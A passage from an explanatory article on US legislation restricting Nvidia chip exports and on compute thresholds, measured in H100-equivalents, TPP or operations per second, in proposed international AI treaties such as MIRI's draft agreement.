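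Supporters see this rigidity as an advantage. Since April 2025 the administration has restricted the H20, allowed it again and then approved the much faster H200. The Business Times notes that a law would stop a future president from trading the controls away.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS is allowed to revise it after 18 months. That would be a shorter version of the delay in the Senate bill.

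### International agreements

Proposed AI treaties have begun to use the same units. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would require signatories to put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. This threshold is about 253,000 TPP, roughly that of seven B200s or a little less than two Rubins. It is about 1/47 of the November 2026 limit on remote access.

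Other proposals set limits in operations per second. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a cap of 10²⁰ for running AI systems. This equals 1.6 billion TPP if the operations use 16-bit numbers and 800 million if they use 8-bit ones. A treaty with a limit in operations per second would also have to specify the bit length, which TPP already includes.

Time affects these limits differently than it affects export controls, because a treaty of this kind is meant to cap what AI systems can do, and better training methods let developers do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 2 within two years to have the same effect. The institute's draft tries to slow these improvements by also restricting research into more efficient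 training methods, but compliance with that restriction would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.
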